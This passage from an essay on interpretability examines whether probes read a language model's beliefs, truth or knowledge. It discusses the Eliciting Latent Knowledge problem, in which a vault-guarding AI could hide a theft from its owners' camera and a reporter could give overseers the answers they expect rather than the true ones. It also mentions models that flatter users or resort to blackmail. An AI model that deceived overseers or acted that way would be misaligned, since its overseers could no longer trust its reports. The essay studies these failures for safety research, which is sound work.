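The score is now 2.65 and the probability of a noun is 0.93. The researcher runs the later layers on the new vector. If the model gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the result supports the suspicion about "waltzes". If nothing changes, the model's mistake may have had another cause, or the later layers may not use the direction that the probe found.

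The step could also have changed something else. A second probe with weights $(1, 2)$ gives a score of 4.5 before and after the step, because its weights are at right angles to $w$. But the score of a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ falls from 2 to 1.27, so the improvement might have come from whatever that probe measures. Harding suggests adding a penalty to the loss whenever a step changes the other probes' outputs.

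Another approach is to copy in the activation from a similar sentence where the word is clearly a noun, but this assumes that the model represents that sentence correctly. Editing the vector directly can produce an activation outside the range that the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. The model's response to such a vector may tell us little about its ordinary behaviour.

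To apply the test to truth, a researcher must decide what counts as a better output. Suppose a model accepts the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. If its task is to answer true-or-false questions, a correction should change its answer to "false". A direction that only controlled the word "false" would also pass this test, so the researcher should also check the model's answers about brain injuries. But if the task is to predict the next words of a self-help article that repeats the claim, the same correction could make the output worse. On Harding's account, the activation could then misrepresent the claim relative to the first task but not the second.

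Harding accepts this and stipulates the task, partly to avoid the dispute over whether a model's states have any meaning apart from human interpretation. This works for a researcher explaining one kind of mistake, but it is awkward for belief, since changing jobs doesn't make a person's false belief true. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) raises a similar worry about representation in general. If someone has a map of Toronto, the map should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

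### Why Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein are concerned with belief specifically, and they propose four criteria:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state is close to logically consistent, covers combinations of statements, and stays the same when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: a single way of decoding the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
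- Use: the model relies on the state, in a role suited to belief, to work out what to output.

A state can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) highlight this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* because it replaces the question of whether a state is a belief with the question of how helpful it is to think of the state as belief-like.

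Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well. If a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, part of the explanation could be that the model correctly represents umbrellas as keeping people dry. If the state we call its belief were wrong about umbrellas and the advice were still good, something else would have to explain it. They also have a practical reason, since researchers gain nothing by calling a state a belief if it is mostly wrong and its errors don't affect what the model does.

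Accuracy also separates beliefs from states that affect behaviour but are not true or false. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to a model's representations of emotions. The evidence for use is strong, because changing these representations changes how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail. But accuracy has no direct analogue, because there is no standard by which the representation would be correct.

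If the state comes in degrees, counting correct answers isn't enough, so Herrmann and Levinstein would use a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, can be written as a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ for giving a true statement a probability of $x$, and $x^2$ for giving a false statement that probability. A state that gives a false statement 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.98, while one that gives it 0.6, which is also on the wrong side of 0.5, gets 0.36. They also suggest testing the model on claims it couldn't reasonably be sure of, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

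### Charity and the choice of questions

The accuracy condition doesn't apply to every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. If the speaker says the same sentence whenever it rains, and we assume they are usually right about the weather, we can guess the sentence means it is raining. Without that assumption, the sentence could mean almost anything.

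The philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity holds that we have to begin by treating a speaker as someone who mostly believes truths, or we can't make sense of their beliefs at all. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein want test questions whose answers are settled and which the model should get right given its training data. That excludes questions about free will, string theory and much of economics. This restriction also makes accuracy a weaker test, because on settled questions the true statements are often the ones that are easy to check online or that scientists accept. A probe could score well by tracking one of those properties instead of truth. A later section covers probes that scored well and then failed on negated sentences.

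David Lewis had a different principle of charity. He thought we should attribute to people even "those errors which we think we would have made" with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein cite both philosophers in support of accuracy, but they acknowledge in a footnote that Lewis is closer to a standard they reject, which they call reasonableness. On that standard, a model's beliefs would only have to be well supported by its evidence, whether or not they were true.

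They admit that reasonableness may be more attractive philosophically than accuracy, since developers control a model's training data and prompts and could mislead it as thoroughly as the demon Descartes imagined deceiving him. But they think reasonableness is much harder to test, because it is difficult to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the high-quality internet. They also argue that true beliefs lead to success, while merely reasonable ones need not.

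### Models trained on outdated or false text

A recent model provides a real example for examining this choice. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on about 54 billion tokens of English text from between 1700 and 1913. They then measured its surprisal, or how improbable the text was under the model, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal was higher for events after 1913, while a modern model's surprisal stayed comparatively flat. Training on old text does seem to have limited what the model predicts.

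Much of the science in such text is out of date. In 1913, for example, few geologists thought that continents move. If a probe found a state in this model that marked "the continents have never moved" as true, the error wouldn't count against the state under the accuracy condition, because the training data gave the model little chance to get the answer right. A researcher would instead test the state on arithmetic or the capital of France.

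To choose these questions, however, the researcher has to judge what the training data supports. That is a judgment about reasonableness, so Herrmann and Levinstein's condition still depends on the standard they wanted to avoid. They rely on it less than Lewis would, because they only have to find questions on which the text clearly supports the truth and don't have to work out which errors it supports elsewhere.

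Reasonableness is also easier to test when researchers know what is in the training data. They could search the 54 billion tokens for what people wrote about continents at the time. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may be the more useful standard for models trained on specially chosen data. But researchers can still be wrong about what the data contains. Luo and colleagues report that another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified the US president in 1936, evidently because some later text had entered the training data. A researcher who trusted the cutoff would have called that belief unreasonable, although the training data contained good evidence for it.

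Another risk with a modern model is confusing what it believes with what it represents other people as believing. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, and its direction was nearly at right angles to that of their truth probe. So a modern model can carry information about what people in 1913 would have accepted without accepting it itself.

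An imaginary case is harder for the accuracy condition. Suppose developers trained a model only on text from an invented world, in which Lima is the capital of France, and the text is similarly wrong about everything else. The model predicts this text very well and reasons from it, concluding that the French president works in Lima. There may be no questions on which this model should have true beliefs, so the accuracy condition has nothing to test. The argument from success doesn't help either, because the model succeeds at predicting its text by representing falsehoods. It is more natural to appeal to reasonableness and say that the model believes what its text supports. Davidson might reply that the text couldn't be wrong about everything. It would still have to be right that France is a country and that capitals are cities, or we'd have no reason to think it was about France.

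Accuracy is therefore a sensible working test for models trained on ordinary text, but it shouldn't be part of the definition of belief.

### Three strengths of the misrepresentation condition

The requirement that a belief be able to be wrong can mean several things. The table separates three of them, with the model that said Sting was a police officer as an example.

| Strength | What it requires in Sting's case |
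|---|---|
| Possible error | The state could represent Sting as a police officer |
| Actual error | The state does represent Sting as a police officer |
| Explanatory error | The state does so, and this is why the model answers "yes" |

Harding's criterion, as stated, requires only possible error, but the formal test is for explanatory error. It counts an activation as misrepresenting a property if and only if correcting the activation improves the output. The test therefore misses errors that cancel out. Suppose someone thinks their ten o'clock train leaves at nine, but their watch is an hour slow without their knowing it. They arrive on time. Correcting only their false belief about the train would make them arrive an hour late and miss it. Harding does say that misrepresentation typically, though not always, harms performance, but the formal definition makes no exception for such cases.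 A correction's failure to help is therefore only weak evidence that the model had the matter right.

Yetman does not make misrepresentation a condition on representation. Instead, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The main argument against adding misrepresentation is that correct representations don't always lead to success, nor incorrect ones to failure. Someone who holds their compass backwards will reliably get lost even with a perfect map of Toronto, while a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map on which only the highways are correct.

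The examples are convincing against explanatory error as a test. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help the highway driver, so by Harding's formal test the map doesn't misrepresent those streets, yet it plainly does. But the examples give no reason to drop possible error. The second map represents Toronto but gets most of it wrong, so it is itself an example of misrepresentation.

Yetman also points out that knowledge represents the world and can't be false. One could reply that this is only a fact about when we use the word "knowledge", since the same state would still be a belief if it turned out to be wrong. Yetman's account covers representation in general, and Yetman grants that belief may need extra conditions such as accuracy, so someone could accept the account and still hold that beliefs must be capable of error.

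Herrmann and Levinstein mention Harding's condition only to call it "redundant for our purposes". They reason that a model with a representation of truth could always misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. Researchers produce such errors on purpose when they switch the values to test whether the model uses the representation. This establishes that error is possible if the state represents truth, but the disjunction problem casts doubt on whether it does. A direction that meant "true or widely repeated" could do well on accuracy, and it would make no mistake when it fired on the claim about brains. The accuracy condition doesn't test for actual errors either, since it mainly covers questions that the model should get right. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to turn to systematically false beliefs once there is a reliable way to identify true ones.

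*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts Harding's criteria but explains misrepresentation, informally, as the possibility of intervening on a representation. This condition is too weak, because researchers can alter any activation, including one that represents nothing and so can't be wrong. Even if a state does represent truth, setting it to the wrong value may create a vector that no text would produce in the model. A better condition would require that the model could reach the wrong value through its own processing, for example after reading misleading text.

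### Misrepresentation and causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a case closer to actual error. A network sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple circuit can do this with three variables: $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, $B_2$ is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

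A network might carry out the same computation in a less obvious way, spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues say it implements the circuit if we can translate the network's states into values of the circuit's variables, and if the translation still holds when we interfere:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the circuit after the matching intervention, and $\tau$ is the translation. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the circuit. This relation is called causal abstraction because the circuit leaves out detail but keeps the pattern of causes and effects.

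Error is clearly possible in the circuit. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets $B_2$ to 0, both the variable and the output are wrong. A trained network could also make such an error without any interference. Suppose there are ten expressions, which makes 100 ordered pairs of faces, and the network treats a frown followed by a grimace as a match. If every pair is equally common, the simple circuit describes the network correctly 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the network represents two different expressions as the same and therefore gives the wrong answer, which would be an explanatory error.

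But there is a second circuit in which $B_2$ means "the same expression, or a frown followed by a grimace". This circuit fits the network perfectly, and according to it the network never misrepresents anything, so the disjunction problem returns. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate description of a system to a more accurate one. They suggest two reasons for this preference. Simpler descriptions may better predict what the system will do, and the larger system may treat its odd response as an error and tend to correct it. Training the network further can partly test the first reason. If the network soon stops confusing frowns with grimaces, the simple circuit predicted its behaviour better.

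Of the three strengths, only the possibility of error is a reasonable requirement for belief. Requiring actual error would be too strict, because a model that never makes a mistake in adding single digits can still have beliefs about sums. But researchers need actual errors as evidence, since a truth detector and a belief reader give the same outputs whenever the model is right. Explanatory errors are better evidence because they connect the state to the model's behavior.

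### How accurate a belief state has to be

Herrmann and Levinstein don't say what percentage of answers would be accurate enough. Harding counts a probe as successful when its loss is below "some threshold", and says that the point at which something counts as a representation depends on our explanatory interests.

A fixed accuracy threshold would be hard to defend because the score depends so much on the mix of questions. Suppose a state is right on 95% of plain questions and 40% of trick questions. It scores 84% on a set that is four-fifths plain questions and 51% on a set that is four-fifths trick questions, although the model is the same.

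A state with a very low accuracy score can still carry a lot of information about truth. If half the statements are true and the errors are spread evenly, a state that is right 5% of the time carries about 0.71 bits, exactly as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Harding's information criterion therefore doesn't match accuracy in this case, although Herrmann and Levinstein say the two correspond directly. A researcher can turn 5% into 95% by reversing the probe's output, but that doesn't determine which statements the model treats as true. If the model asserts and reasons from the statements that are mostly false, it has mostly false beliefs, however much information its activations carry.

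We can defend an accuracy threshold more easily if we compare the state's accuracy with the model's, because we required accuracy to explain the model's success. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the state is right on 60 of the 100. Then the model answered at least 30 questions correctly while the state was wrong, and a true belief can't explain those answers. How accurate the state must be depends on how much of the model's success we want it to explain. This standard is less useful for a model that rarely succeeds, though such a model might still have beliefs.

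Some researchers do without accuracy entirely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases with an uncertain yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of them. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

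$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(z),$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question. For highly capable models, a $z$ inferred from one group of answers ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The calculation of $z$ doesn't use the correct answer. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones, and advised and bet accordingly, could do as well on this test as an accurate model, so the test is useful for checking models with false beliefs. But it doesn't settle how good the predictions must be before we attribute belief to a model, and because $z$ is calculated from outputs alone, it doesn't identify an internal state that a probe could read.

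The test also suggests how to recognise a system whose beliefs are mostly false. It would have low accuracy but give the same answers to rephrased questions, and it would draw the conclusions that follow from its errors. Its failures would also be predictable. For example, a model that believed that umbrellas let rain through would recommend something else in a storm. If it recommended an umbrella anyway, another error might be cancelling out the first, as with the slow watch. But if the model's behaviour hardly ever followed the errors in the state, the probe would more likely have found something other than the model's beliefs.

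## Knowledge and belief in eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI safety about facts that a model has worked out internally but that don't show in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. Despite the problem's name, some later work on it is about belief.

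### The diamond and the camera

An AI system controls the vault's machinery, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes some footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows the plan. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for plans whose footage they would approve.

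Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond after blocking the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The footage looks the same in both cases, so the owners would approve both plans.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the screen. It correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robbery, which it could hardly do without working out that the camera no longer shows the room. If the owners could ask it whether the diamond is still there, they could reject the second plan without understanding the trick.

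This is plausible for a predictor that works through events step by step, but another might instead have learned that the picture stays still after certain actions. Christiano and colleagues themselves imagine a model that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about memes, without representing what any individual believes. Such a model would predict well but have no view on some of the questions we'd want to ask it.

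### Two reporters with the same score

The developers add a reporter, a second output that answers people's questions using the predictor's internal states. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. They suppose that the predictor and the owners each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which probabilities link causes to effects. The owners' net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

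The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts its position into the owners' terms. If those variables represent the diamond as gone, the translator answers "no" when asked whether it is there. The human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to predict what a person would conclude. It answers "yes" in the same case, because the footage would convince a person that the diamond is there.

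The footage in the training scenes never misleads anyone, so both reporters answer every question correctly and get the same score. This is a case of aliasing, because the predictor's conclusion matches the one a person would reach on every training example. If people mislabel some scenes predictably, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove versions of both points for idealised agents that act optimally under all conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent will give the answers the evaluator believes, whether or not they are true. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a method that judges agents only by performance may still produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator believes.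 The second theorem does not establish how likely this is.

One possible remedy is for an operator to stage robberies that would deceive other people, and to label the scenes using their knowledge of the trick. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would mislabel these scenes and be penalized. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, would label them correctly and still miss tricks that no person could think of.

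Another proposal checks whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many scenes. Suppose a pattern of actions leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, but people think it does so only 1% of the time. Suppose also that the vault successfully defends the diamond 1% of the time. The footage then shows a diamond in about half of the scenes. A person who sees one of these scenes thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of scenes but almost never reports both, whereas two independent events that each occurred in 25% of scenes would occur together in about 6%. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern. This check needs no ground-truth labels, but Christiano and colleagues describe how a more complex bad reporter could adjust its answers to pass.

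### What "knowledge" means in the problem

Christiano and colleagues often put "know" in quotation marks and say they have no formal definition of knowledge. They list seven features of a case that together strongly suggest a model knew of a better answer than the one it gave. For example, the question must clearly be about something in the world, and the model must understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the model's computation must also be reliably correlated with the thing in question, and the correlation must help the model do its task. These last two requirements resemble Harding's criteria of information and use. Christiano and colleagues leave doubtful cases to human judgment and set aside borderline ones, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

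None of the seven features concerns a model's capacity for error. One includes the assumption that the better answer is right, so the list describes something close to knowledge in the ordinary sense and leaves out false belief. But the direct translator, the reporter that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for, reports whatever the predictor has concluded. The paper acknowledges that an operator may think of a trick that deceives even the predictor, in which case the translator would answer wrongly and lose points. Ground-truth labels would therefore penalise the translator for accurately reporting the predictor's conclusion.

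"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires that a solution never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. This standard accepts either answer when a truth detector and a belief reader disagree. Suppose that a trick has convinced the predictor that the diamond is in the room when it isn't. A reporter that answers "yes" meets the standard, because the predictor doesn't know that "no" is better. A reporter that answers "no" also meets it, because "no" is the right answer and so nobody can know that it is worse.

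Later descriptions of the problem differ on this point. Friedl and colleagues define it as training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it in terms of internal features that track the truth, but then says the direct translator reports what the model represents, which could be false. The project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, refers in a single sentence to models' beliefs, to things they know, and to information that we might fail to recover. A probe could succeed at one of these three targets and fail at another.

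### Truth, justification and luck

Philosophers call knowledge factive because a person can know only what is true. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* gives an example in which even the question "Does Mara know that it is raining?" presupposes that it is raining. The question "Does Mara believe that it is raining?" does not presuppose this.

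A true belief can be a lucky guess, so philosophers have traditionally added that knowledge requires justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief isn't enough. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't seem to know it. Similarly, if the vault's camera froze on an old picture while the diamond happened to stay where it was, the predictor's belief that the diamond was there would be true only by luck.

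Attempts to repair the definition have failed, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson takes this as evidence that knowledge isn't belief plus something else. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right. *Should Knowledge Come First?* (2014) summarises his view: we should use knowledge to explain evidence and justification, not the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* covers more than a dozen later theories that give knowledge this priority.

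Bricker (2023), in *Knowledge as a (Non‑factive) Mental State*, points out that if knowledge is a factive mental state, a person can gain or lose it because of changes in the world with which they have no causal contact. This matters for probes. Suppose the predictors for two vaults have identical activations and believe, on good evidence, that the diamond is there. In one vault, a thief has just swapped the diamond without leaving any trace the sensors could detect. Only the other predictor can know that its diamond is there, and a probe that reads only activations could not distinguish the two. This follows from factivity, so it holds even if Williamson is wrong about mental states. A probe might read the belief, but someone would still have to check the diamond to find out whether the belief was knowledge.

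### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each. The table shows the main responses.

| A model knows a claim if... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| the claim is true and the model believes it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
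| the belief is also justified | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the claim is in the model's store of knowledge, with no further analysis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| the claim is true and the model believes it because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model believes the claim and this helps it predict correctly | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The sample included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so small differences mean little. The two groups differed more clearly on whether current models know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

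Fierro and colleagues attribute the third definition to Williamson, but it fits poorly with the view that knowledge is factive. On its simplest reading, as they note, a model knows whatever it outputs, which would include falsehoods. The low support for this definition is therefore not good evidence against Williamson.

Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it said yes. It also said that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but that mammals don't lay eggs. Their full version of the first definition requires the model to believe whatever follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. By this definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by the second definition, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. It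 also knows it by the fifth, because its related beliefs are mostly right.

The first verdict seems too harsh. Many people who know that platypuses lay eggs would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. The example also shows how demanding the requirement is, since hardly anyone believes everything that follows from what they know.

Researchers who want to measure knowledge often choose a definition they can compute. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures knowledge by how often a model's scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Like Villuri and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't cover false beliefs.

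### Three targets when the model is confidently wrong

The third target, information, is the least demanding. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano describes latent "knowledge" as whatever a model builds up about the world because it is useful for its task, such as the positions and velocities of objects in a video. A model can have this kind of information without drawing the conclusion that interests us. Similarly, Chalmers notes that a model could have the concepts "kill" and "humans" active whether it represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when a model represents a complete proposition, it might only be supposing it. The vault's predictor, for instance, represents robberies that would happen only under plans the system never follows.

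Suppose the predictor also receives readings from a scale under the pedestal. A thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy that is a tenth of a gram lighter. The predictor's activations record the change in weight, and its parameters store the fact that thieves use glass copies, but it never combines the two. It assigns a probability of 97% to the diamond still being there. The table compares this case with two others.

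| What happens | What the model knows | What it believes | What its states contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works out that a screen is hiding a theft | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone | Evidence of the theft |
| A lighter copy deceives it | Neither that the diamond is there nor that it is gone | The diamond is there | Evidence of the swap, never put together |
| A perfect copy deceives it | Neither that the diamond is there nor that it is gone | The diamond is there | No evidence of the swap |

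In the first case, a method that reads any of the three targets could warn the owners. In the second, a method that reads what the predictor believes would report that the diamond is there, while a report of what it knows would have to leave the question open. A probe trained on other swaps might use the scale reading to output "no", which would be correct, but the probe would have drawn that conclusion, not the predictor. In the third case, no probe could do better than the predictor.

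Friedl and colleagues describe a similar contrast with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate and repeats a wrong call. Another has linesmen who are always right, but believes someone has bribed them and rejects a correct call. Both referees are honest but wrong, the first because of misleading information and the second because of a mistaken view of the world.

To make this precise, they call an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ truthful if $Y = y$, and honest if

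$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \geq P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}.$$

Here $P_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities and $o$ for what it observes. They prove that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers are always true if it observes enough to settle the question and is capable enough to use what it observes. The first referee lacks the observations, and the second lacks the capability. Agents in this framework always make the best use of their picture of the world. An agent can therefore have the wrong picture, but it can't fail to connect two facts, as the predictor does with the lighter copy. So the theorem doesn't cover real models that have the information for a belief but don't form it.

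The gap also changes the effect of training on true answers. Friedl and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for true answers encourages honesty, because the agent does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely. This argument works when the system that holds the beliefs also gives the answers. But a truth probe is a separate classifier, so rewarding it for true answers trains it to predict the truth as accurately as it can from the model's activations, and its predictions may be more accurate than the model's own.

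### What an overseer would want to read

Even when the predictor is confidently wrong, the owners need to know its beliefs to anticipate what the system will do. A system that takes the diamond to be safe won't lock the doors or raise an alarm, even if its activations contain evidence of the theft. Chalmers likewise argues that to understand an AI system we need to know its goals and its model of the world, much as we explain people by their desires and beliefs.

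Reading beliefs also shows where the model goes wrong. A guard who weighs the supposed diamond and finds that it is a glass copy can compare this with the belief reader's "yes" and learn that such copies fool the predictor. A truth detector that answered "no" would help recover the diamond but would hide the predictor's mistake. Belief also matters for judging honesty, because a system that announces that the diamond is safe is lying only if it believes otherwise. A truth detector can't distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake.

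On the other hand, the owners' most urgent question is about the diamond, not the predictor. Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans, and only ten would keep the diamond safe. The predictor judges those ten correctly, along with 980 of the other 990, so 99% of its beliefs are true. A perfect belief reader would report 20 plans as safe, and half of them would lose the diamond. A more thorough search could make this worse by finding more plans that the predictor misjudges.

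A list of the plans that the predictor *knows* to be safe would contain only good ones, as the decision requires. But if the predictor is in the same kind of state about all 20 plans, nobody can produce that list from its activations. The owners could get closer to such a list by using information that the predictor has overlooked, or by testing how often its beliefs are true for the kind of plan that the search selects, since its average accuracy over all plans would be a poor guide.

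They would also need to know how confident the predictor is. Suppose it gives a probability of 40% that the diamond is in the vault, 35% that it is in a robber's pack and 25% that it is out of the country. "In the vault" is then the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition, even though the predictor gives a 60% probability that the diamond is somewhere else. We wouldn't ordinarily say that the predictor believed the diamond was in the vault, and an owner who heard only that answer would be misled.

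The owners could use both a belief reader and a truth detector. The two would disagree about the lighter copy, which would suggest that the diamond was gone and that the predictor had missed something. To interpret the disagreement, however, the owners would have to know which probe was which, and they couldn't learn this from high scores on scenes that the predictor understands. Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training probes on consistency instead of truth labels, and to test for it by training models to make known errors. If the copy were perfect, both probes would answer "yes", and someone would have to examine the diamond itself.

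## What a perfectly accurate probe would show

If someone offered the owners of the vault a probe that was always right about the diamond, they should take it. But they shouldn't describe its output as what the predictor believes, because the predictor is sometimes wrong. The same argument applies to any model with false beliefs:

1. The model has false beliefs about some of the statements in a test set.
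2. A belief reader's output matches the model's belief about every statement, so it is wrong about the world wherever the belief is false.
3. The probe's output is right about every statement in the set.
4. Therefore, where the model has a false belief, the probe's output doesn't match what the model believes.

The conclusion covers only the statements the model is wrong about. On the rest, the probe's output matches the model's belief, but an encyclopedia would match it too, so the match is no evidence that the probe gets its output from the belief.

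### How many beliefs a probe must misread

Real probes make mistakes, so we need a version of the argument for imperfect ones. Suppose every belief is either yes or no. Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy and $b$ the accuracy of the model's beliefs. The probe misreads a belief when its output differs from the belief. Since there are only two possible answers, the output and the belief must agree if both are wrong. The probe therefore misreads a belief exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

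Let $o$ be the share of statements on which both are wrong. The share that the probe misreads is then

$$m = (1-a) + (1-b) - 2o.$$

If the errors never overlap, $o$ is 0 and $m$ is as large as it can be. If the smaller set of errors lies entirely inside the larger, $m$ falls to the difference between the two accuracies. So

$$|a-b| \;\le\; m \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b),$$

where the upper limit assumes that $a + b$ is at least 1. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give equivalent limits on how often two classifiers can agree. They compared people with image-recognition networks and found that the two groups' errors coincided little more often than chance would predict.

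| Probe's accuracy | Beliefs' accuracy | Fewest misread | Misread if errors are independent | Most misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | 12% | 17.1% | 18% |
| 85% | 85% | 0% | 25.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 97% | 50% | 47% | 50% | 53% |

In the top row, which covers 1,000 statements, the model has 150 false beliefs. The probe is wrong only 30 times, so it can repeat at most 30 of the model's mistakes. It therefore misreads between 120 and 180 beliefs, including at least 80% of the false ones, the beliefs a researcher would most want to find.

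Matching the accuracy of a model's beliefs does little to prove that a probe reads them correctly. If the probe and the beliefs are both 85% accurate on 1,000 statements, the probe might make the same 150 mistakes as the model and read every belief correctly. It might also make 150 different mistakes, in which case it would misread 300 beliefs, including all 150 false ones.

Nor does a high rate of agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

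$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if one of two equally accurate classifiers copies some of its responses from the other and gives the rest independently, kappa is the share it copies. Suppose the probe and the beliefs are both 85% accurate and the probe misreads 15% of the beliefs. Kappa is then $(0.85 - 0.745)/(1 - 0.745) = 0.41$, so the probe behaves as if it copied the model's belief 41% of the time. For a perfectly accurate probe, kappa is 0, however accurate the model is.

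Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend choosing test items so that the classifier used as the reference gets half of them right. For a probe, this means a test set on which half of the model's beliefs are false, as in the bottom row of the table. A probe with 97% accuracy on such a set would have to misread at least 47% of the beliefs. A probe that read every belief correctly would score 50% against the ground-truth labels, the same as guessing.

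Even a probe that reproduces all of a model's mistakes might not be reading its beliefs. Geirhos and colleagues note that two sorting algorithms can give identical outputs by different methods. Similarly, if all of a model's false beliefs are popular misconceptions, a probe that tracks how often people repeat a claim could make the same errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related problem in lie detection. Its probes could still distinguish which instructions a model had received when applied to inserted text that stated no answer and so contained no lie to detect.

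### Answers as a stand-in for beliefs

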